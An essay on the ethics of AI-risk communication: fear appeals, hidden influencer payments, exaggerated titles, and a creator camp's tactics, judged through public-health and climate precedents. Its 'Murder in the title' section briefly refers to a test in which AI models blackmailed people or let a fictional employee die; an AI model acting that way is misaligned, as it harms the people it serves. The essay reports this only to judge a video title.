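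Two people who took short timelines seriously gave up ordinary plans but stayed active. Alice Blair told Forbes in 2025 that she left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Nate Soares told The Atlantic the same year that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. He spends his time campaigning for a halt. Someone who dropped out of college and did nothing else would have lost much more.

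Abandoning a plan also makes little sense on most estimates of the risk. Suppose a 30-year-old puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, which is lower than Evan Hubinger's estimate. They still have a 90% chance of reaching 40 and needing their degree and their savings. A higher estimate would weaken this argument, but it would have to be very high to justify no longer saving at all. People who warn about extinction seldom explain this, and a listener who hears only that extinction is likely may not work it out.

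There is little data on how many people are in this position. The polls taken in September 2026 asked whether people were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and a person can be concerned without it affecting their daily life. Experiments on AI warnings haven't measured lasting distress either.

In the best-known survey of distress about a global danger, Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Over half agreed that humanity is doomed, and about four in ten were hesitant to have children. Young people also see floods and heatwaves for themselves, so the survey can't show how much of their distress came from warnings.

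A study of doomscrolling, the habit of reading one piece of bad news after another, comes closer to isolating the media's role. Reza Shabahang and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 800 students in Iran and the United States. Those who doomscrolled more also reported more existential anxiety, or anxiety about death and life's meaning. The study is correlational, so anxious people may instead be seeking out bad news. It also covered bad news in general, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single AI video.

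### What a careful communicator can do

The easiest precaution is to end a warning with a lawful action that the listener can take. Health studies found that messages were more persuasive when they described an effective response, so this should not make a campaign less persuasive. Nobody has tested whether it also reduces distress or makes violence less likely, although the surveys by Tausch and colleagues suggest that it might. It would probably help most if the action had some chance of success, since a listener who writes one letter and sees nothing change may lose faith in politics.

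A second precaution is to avoid casting people as villains or using the language of combat. Kalmoe's experiment is direct evidence against violent metaphors, and Velez and Liu found that harsh attacks strengthened the views of the people they targeted. A campaign can still criticize what a company does without treating its head as the enemy, but it may reach fewer people, because hostile posts tend to do well in feeds.

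Speakers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. When Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) gave people facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, adding a numerical range lowered trust only slightly. Admitting uncertainty might make a warning less alarming, however, as the 5% figure may have done in the tests by AI Impacts. A campaigner who leaves out a number for that reason keeps listeners more frightened than the evidence justifies.

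Organizers can also set rules for their own communities. The attack came a few days before the launch of Plz Don't Kill Us, the creators' camp in Berkeley, and one of its two founders spent eight hours deciding whether to go ahead. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, the founder, who writes as ratorthodox, worried that selecting creators who could go viral meant selecting people who are good at provoking anger. The camp went ahead with a conduct policy that would prohibit misleading content and incitement to violence. Such a rule can keep creators from calling for an attack, but viewers can still think of one themselves. PauseAI's moderators enforced a similar rule, and the one message they flagged was merely ambiguous.

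Testing these precautions would be cheap because researchers already pay thousands of people to read warnings about AI. They could add questions about anxiety, sleep, plans for the future and support for violence, then repeat them a month later. They would need very large samples to detect an effect on the few people most at risk, but a few thousand participants would be enough to find out whether the warnings worsen an ordinary person's sleep.

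## When is it right to optimize a warning?

A communicator who takes all these precautions still has to decide how much accuracy to trade for attention. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to Discover magazine in 1989. As a scientist, he felt bound to include every doubt and caveat, but as a human being who wanted to prevent a climate disaster, he needed media coverage, which meant that "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

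People who quoted Schneider usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in APS News, a newsletter for physicists, and attributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. In his reply, Schneider denied that the ends justify the means. He recommended that speakers use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also said they should tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a value judgment.

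Schneider's editorial *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988) compares the weather to a roll of dice with many faces, some warm and some cold. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. News coverage had linked that summer's heat and drought to global warming, mostly with very little science, and Schneider feared that climate scientists would lose some credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. Readers can see from the metaphor why loaded dice would matter, and also that one hot summer can't show whether the dice are loaded.

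The uncertainty is part of the image, so an editor can't cut it without losing the warning. Schneider's advice to write at several lengths helps less online, where most people who see a video's title never click on it, let alone look for a book.

AI campaigners don't have a metaphor as good as the dice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. The comparison conveys urgency well, but it makes the number sound firmer than it is. Engineers can estimate a plane's risk from tests and past crashes, whereas an AI researcher's 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

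### Fear in public health

Health campaigners have argued over the same problem for decades. *Fear appeals in social marketing* (Hastings, Stead and Webb, 2004) objected to frightening campaigns on practical and ethical grounds. Researchers in laboratory studies made people watch the message, questioned them soon afterwards and relied too heavily on students. The few evaluations of real campaigns usually found weaker effects and some unintended harm. Hastings and colleagues worried that such campaigns could cause chronic anxiety among the people most at risk and widen inequality, because better-off people respond more than poorer people do. They suggested praising good behaviour or using humour instead.

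The point about inequality applies differently to AI. A computer science student who becomes frightened of superintelligence can change careers to work on the problem, while a cleaner with the same fear can do little more than send an email. Campaigns that reach millions of people therefore worry many who have little power to act.

Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon also examined the ethics of health campaigns in 2004, and *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2017), from the Canadian public health centre NCCHPP, turns their discussion into questions for campaigners. Does the message exaggerate statistics or present uncertain information as certain? Does it ask people to do things they can't do, or leave them feeling powerless? All of these questions also apply to a video about AI extinction.

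By 2016 Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild thought the evidence showed that fear usually works, leaving the question "not can we, but should we?" They argued that fear can help people choose more freely by making them grasp a danger they had known only as a statistic. But they did not think this excused deception or exaggeration (passages in BioEdge, *Does fear change behaviour?*). Chapman (2018), in a more combative editorial on the ethics of fear campaigns, called it "a perverse ethics" to keep life-changing information from the public because it upsets some people. He also noted that critics who call frightening campaigns ineffective rarely complain about cheerful campaigns that fail.

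Bayer and Fairchild recommended fear only in some cases. In their Undark article *In Public Health’s Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (2021), they advised against the frightening COVID-19 messages that some health experts wanted. Armed protesters had turned up at health officials' offices and homes, and the public might have dismissed even a justified fear campaign as political manipulation. AI campaigners face a similar risk, since many people already suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

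Brown and Whiting (2014), in *The ethics of distress*, list five conditions that a distressing campaign should meet:

- It works.
- Its benefits outweigh the harm and the interference with people's choices.
- No equally effective but more acceptable alternative exists.
- It interferes with other moral concerns as little as possible.
- The people running it explain themselves to the public, and ideally consult it first.

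Brown and Whiting's first condition requires evidence that a distressing message works better than a calm version of the same message. For AI, that evidence is thin and varies with the message's goal. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, fear helped the case for a pause in development more than the case for a regulator.

AI campaigns also call for more care than health campaigns, for two reasons. Experts agree that smoking kills, but they disagree about whether AI will. And a health ministry answers to voters, while a campaign group answers mainly to its donors.

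### Fernandez's case for reach

Ronny Fernandez, one of the two founders of Plz Don't Kill Us, defends optimizing warnings about AI in the essay he published as ratorthodox. His main argument is that companies are racing to build superintelligence, everyone alive bears the risk, and other things being equal, it is better for more people to know. He distrusts complicated arguments for keeping quiet, and thinks one would have to be unusually strong to outweigh this simple argument for speaking.

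But "don't mislead millions of people" is a simple argument too. His case also depends on the danger being real, which the essay assumes. If it is real, people are entitled to a fair account of it, including how far the experts disagree.

Fernandez then pictures a graph with a warning's reach on one axis and the quality of its reasoning on the other. A warning is on the frontier if nobody could improve it on one axis without making it worse on the other. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about the best point on the frontier, but that it is unlikely to be at either end. A flawless video that nobody watches does no good, and he thinks existing careful videos mostly reach young men with a technical education.

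This is a good reply to anyone who treats every loss of rigour as disqualifying. But it is little help to creators unless making their videos more accurate would lose views. Many videos could become more accurate without losing any, and a creator who appeals to the trade-off may never have checked whether theirs could. Platforms give creators figures for reach within hours but none for accuracy, so a creator who aims for a balance and adjusts each video to those figures will drift towards reach.

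His most useful idea is to distinguish winning attention from manufacturing conviction. People prefer to hear arguments from attractive presenters. Fernandez thinks this is mostly fine if it gets them to watch, and "sad" if it makes the argument more convincing. Researchers could separate the two effects by paying people to watch a whole video with either a more or a less attractive presenter. If the more attractive presenter still changes more minds, some viewers are responding to the presenter's looks rather than the argument. The effects are harder to separate in titles. Someone who scrolls past sees only the title, so a word the creator picked to get attention also shapes what that person believes.

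Fernandez concedes several points to his critics. He accepts that newcomers judge a cause by the average quality of the arguments they meet, so many weak videos can discredit strong ones. He also accepts that choosing creators who are good at provoking anger will produce some who would rather win than find out whether they are right. He even calls his own side promoters of a moral panic, although he thinks the panic is justified. The people behind earlier panics, such as the one over the game Dungeons & Dragons in the 1980s, were also confident that theirs were justified, and they have a bad record.

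His answer is to follow only rules that he would want people on the wrong side of history to follow. This is the strongest part of the essay because it doesn't depend on him being right about AI. It also weakens his opening argument, since the campaigners against Dungeons & Dragons would have agreed that more people should know about the danger. His rules for creators hold up better because they would have restrained a movement that was wrong. He would correct an honest mistake, disown a creator who kept misleading people through carelessness, and tolerate no incitement to violence. Superintelligence is a complicated subject, and he admits that the rules are hard to apply to such subjects, where he may sense that a video makes people "dumber" without being able to prove it.

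### Three tests

One test of a persuasive technique is whether it would work as well for a false claim. *Appeal to fear in health care* gives two warnings with the same structure, one that smoking kills, so you should quit, and another that vaccines cause autism, so you shouldn't vaccinate your child. Only the first is true, but a frightening picture could persuade people of either. An explanation of how training might give an AI system unintended aims does better on this test, because a listener can look for the weak step.

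Used alone, the false-claim test rules out far too much, because clear sentences, good lighting and a likeable presenter help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Arguments don't reliably pass it either, since the dummy argument about music in the AI Impacts poll did about as well as the real ones.

One test is whether the audience would object if it knew how the creators had made the content and who had paid for it. This disclosure test catches hidden sponsors and fake spontaneity, but people also object to things that deceive nobody. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) cites a July 2026 Rainey Center survey in which 48% of respondents said that campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if they disclosed the payments. Sympathetic audiences, by contrast, may forgive nearly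 anything done for their cause. Creators who only imagine the audience's answer will probably imagine a favorable one, so it would be better to ask a hundred viewers.

Experts' estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle easily whether the alarm is proportionate to the evidence. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and Evan Hubinger put it above 10%. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Multiplying the odds by the stakes doesn't help, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would make almost any amount of alarm seem proportionate.

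Judging urgency and confidence separately works better. A speaker's urgency can reflect what is at stake, but their confidence should reflect the evidence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that if this happened "most people could die". The warning is very alarming, but he makes it conditional, presents the expectation as his own, and writes "could". Proportionate urgency and confidence are not enough on their own, however, because a measured video can still conceal its sponsor.

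### "Murder" in the title

The best defence of Drew Spartz's decision to replace "blackmail" with "murder" in his video's title is that the new word was accurate in a sense, since several models did let the employee die. A title also has no room to explain an experiment's design, and the rest of the video stayed closer to the paper. The video reached millions of people who would otherwise have seen nothing.

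"Murder" would win clicks for an invented story just as easily, but so would most good titles, so the disclosure test is more informative. Viewers might not mind learning that Spartz had searched the paper for a stronger word after the video flopped. They would have better grounds for complaint if they learned that the dead employee was fictional and that researchers had left the models few other options. The title also fails on proportion, because it presented a secondary result from a contrived test as the main finding.

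The word itself was defensible, but the title had room for "in a test" and should have included it. The addition might reduce clicks, though nobody knows by how much. YouTube's tool for showing different titles to different people could measure the effect. If the honest title drew nearly as many views, the defence that accuracy had to give way to reach would fail. If it drew far fewer, the extra viewers the original title attracted would mostly be people who thought someone had died.

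### Paid posts and the law

Federal rules in the United States barely cover paid political posts. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, people who promote a product should disclose any connection to the seller that would affect how an audience judges the endorsement. The Guides are not regulations, but the FTC may investigate advertisers who ignore them. They don't cover politics. The Federal Election Commission's disclaimer rules do, but they generally apply only when someone pays a platform directly, according to CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*.

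A campaign that pays a social media company to spread an influencer's post must disclose the payment. But if it pays the influencer to make the post, no federal rule requires the influencer to disclose that, according to The Nightly's *The new dark money*. Sean Cooksey, then the election commission's Republican chair, argued that regulating influencers was impractical and that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. Semafor reported in May 2026 that federal campaigns use the gap between the two agencies to keep this spending secret.

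Some states go further. California can fine violators up to $5,000 per violation, and Texas adopted a rule in 2024 that requires disclaimers on paid political posts, according to Fortune (2026). But bills failed in Utah and Georgia, and California's regulator closed an investigation into undisclosed posts for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor without fining anyone. TikTok's terms ban paid political posts, but campaigns buy them anyway. In one case reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the disclosures ended up in a hidden section of the comments.

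A sponsored video that asks viewers to write to their representative about AI doesn't sell a product and usually doesn't back a candidate, so it probably falls outside both sets of federal rules. Its makers have to decide for themselves what to disclose.

One defence of saying little about payment is that paid creators can be sincere, and Linzer and colleagues accept that they often are. A creator who already fears superintelligence and takes $5,000 to say so has not lied about their opinion. Another defence is that a group that discloses everything may be at a disadvantage, because the other side also pays. Most of the posts that Model Republic traced to probable pro-industry campaigns carried no label.

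But payment affects which of a creator's beliefs the audience hears, and how often. Its influence can also spread through friendships. An influencer in Los Angeles told Fortune that he became interested in Steyer after a trusted friend suggested looking into him. The friend had taken money to post about Steyer. Secret payments also hurt creators who take no money, because commenters now regularly accuse them of being paid, and each undisclosed deal that comes to light makes the accusation more believable.

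Hidden payment is the easiest of these practices to judge. It is wrong even where it is legal, because it works only while the audience doesn't know about the payment, and one sentence of disclosure would fix it. The FTC's standard for products, which is to disclose whatever would affect how people judge the message, is a good one to adopt voluntarily. It would cover a month of free housing at Lighthaven as well as a fee. The presenter should name the sponsor aloud near the start, rather than leaving the disclosure to the comments.

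Sponsorship is acceptable with that disclosure, though it won't satisfy everyone. Disclosure doesn't address the concern of Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI. She told the Inquirer that the money flowing to both camps had polarized the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as a side to join or oppose.

### From job advice to extinction

Message tests suggest that Americans care more about jobs than about extinction. Advice that circulated among creators at the camp in July therefore proposed offering worried workers a free half-hour course on how to avoid losing their job to AI. The course would explain automation, feedback loops and competition between companies, then use those ideas to show that humanity will probably lose control and die. A two-minute quiz on spotting deepfakes could serve the same purpose by collecting people's email addresses.

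The tactic has a respectable defence, since teachers also start from what students already care about. Someone who understands why companies feel pressure to automate quickly is well placed to understand why they might build something dangerous, so moving from one subject to the other isn't a trick. Students would also get what they were promised, and they could leave before the end.

The course has trouble with the false-claim test, because a sect could recruit with the same kind of course. It also has trouble with the disclosure test. If the first page said, "We made this course because we want you to worry about human extinction," some people would carry on, and others would leave and be glad they had been told. If the designers would rather not print that sentence, they already know it could affect whether people continue.

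The job advice itself is also a problem. A designer whose real goal is to raise concern about extinction will choose lessons that lead there, even if a warehouse worker would benefit more from an hour on local training schemes. Nobody can say with much confidence which jobs AI will replace first, so the course might lead someone to turn down a decent job.

A job course is acceptable if people who know about careers would recommend it without its last section, and if its organizers tell students about that section at the start. The quiz is harder to defend because it gives people almost none of the protection they came for and mainly builds a mailing list. Its organizers would need to tell people who wants their addresses and why before asking for them.

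Creators can also talk about jobs because jobs matter. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame Fellowship's creators, posts on TikTok about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora. Such posts don't need a hidden aim. The direct approach may also work better than people who use the tactic assume. According to the Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the research group Palisade Research, told creators at the fellowship's closing event that he practises on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers by saying, "I think we might all die," and that they usually ask to hear more.

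### Doom without uncertainty

Ladish's sentence also bears on the last practice. Three of its six words, "I think" and "might," express doubt, and it still stops a conversation. Schneider blamed twenty-second television spots for the loss of caveats, but a speaker can express doubt in a second.

Some people leave doubt out of their warnings because they have little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Softening the title to match other experts' views would misrepresent theirs, which is also a kind of dishonesty. A warning can also reasonably leave out probabilities when the precaution is easy. A sign on an electricity substation reads "Danger of death", although most people who climb the fence survive.

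The comparison with the sign breaks down because people give up nothing by staying off a fence, whereas a worldwide halt to superintelligence would be a large sacrifice if the danger were small. Voters therefore need to know how likely the danger is, and a title that states one side's conclusion as fact does not give them that information. It also fails the proportion test because it expresses much more confidence than most researchers report.

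Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly state their conclusion without hedging, provided they make clear that it is their own and that most experts put the odds much lower. A creator who picked up the same line at a month-long camp, or a presenter reading a sponsor's script, cannot fairly do the same, because the certainty isn't theirs. Schneider's advice to say which probabilities are subjective applies to all of them.

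Speakers also have a selfish reason to admit doubt. In 1988 Schneider feared that a single cold summer would discredit warnings about global warming. Jacob Coxon's post said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If we reach 2030 safely, that won't refute a 10% estimate, but it will make anyone who promised catastrophe look foolish, and probably the more careful speakers too.

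### Distress, misuse and the cost of silence

In 2007 an anti-smoking advertisement drew 774 formal complaints in Britain, the most of any advertisement that year. Brown and Whiting report that most complaints about such advertisements concerned distress, especially to children, but they don't think the complaints settle whether an agency should run the advertisements. They propose that the effort put into justifying a message should match the harm it might do. Colleagues can check a factual leaflet for adults, but a campaign that uses traumatic images or targets vulnerable people needs a more rigorous review and testing on a small audience first.

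By that standard, a dramatized video about machines taking over the world, posted on a platform full of teenagers, needs much more review than a written explanation of AI risk, which needs little. People can't consent to what appears in their feed, so the most disturbing material belongs inside the video after a warning, not in the thumbnail.

Misuse is a harder problem because a speaker can't test for it. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, anyone who warns about extinction has to treat violence by a listener as foreseeable. That alone is not a reason to stop, since a rule against any speech that might move one person in a hundred million to violence would also stop journalists from reporting on corrupt politicians. But speakers should take easy precautions, such as suggesting a lawful way to act and avoiding talk of enemies. They should take more precautions the harder they have worked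 to provoke strong feelings. A creator who tested ten thumbnails to find the most frightening one therefore has a greater duty than a researcher who published a dry paper and didn't choose its readers' emotions.

Failing to warn people can also harm them. Schneider told scientists who avoided public debate that they were leaving it to others and were partly to blame if they disliked the result. Chapman had stronger evidence of such harm, because smokers do die for lack of a warning they take seriously. With AI, the harm is hypothetical, since it occurs only if the danger is real and a warning would have helped.

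Fernandez's rule about the wrong side of history is a better guide than calculating the expected number of lives saved, because it allows a mistaken movement to argue and organize, but not to deceive. A campaign that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But nobody can measure a change that small, so anyone can claim to have made it and use the same calculation to justify any lie that sounds useful.

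Keeping quiet about the risk also does harm, whatever the odds. Some people would accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for cures and cheaper goods, and others would refuse it. Neither group can say so if nobody tells them about the risk, so people who think the danger is small also have a duty to speak. An engineer who privately puts the risk at 10% and keeps quiet takes that choice away from the public, and so does a company that pays for cheerful posts and leaves out what its own researchers fear.
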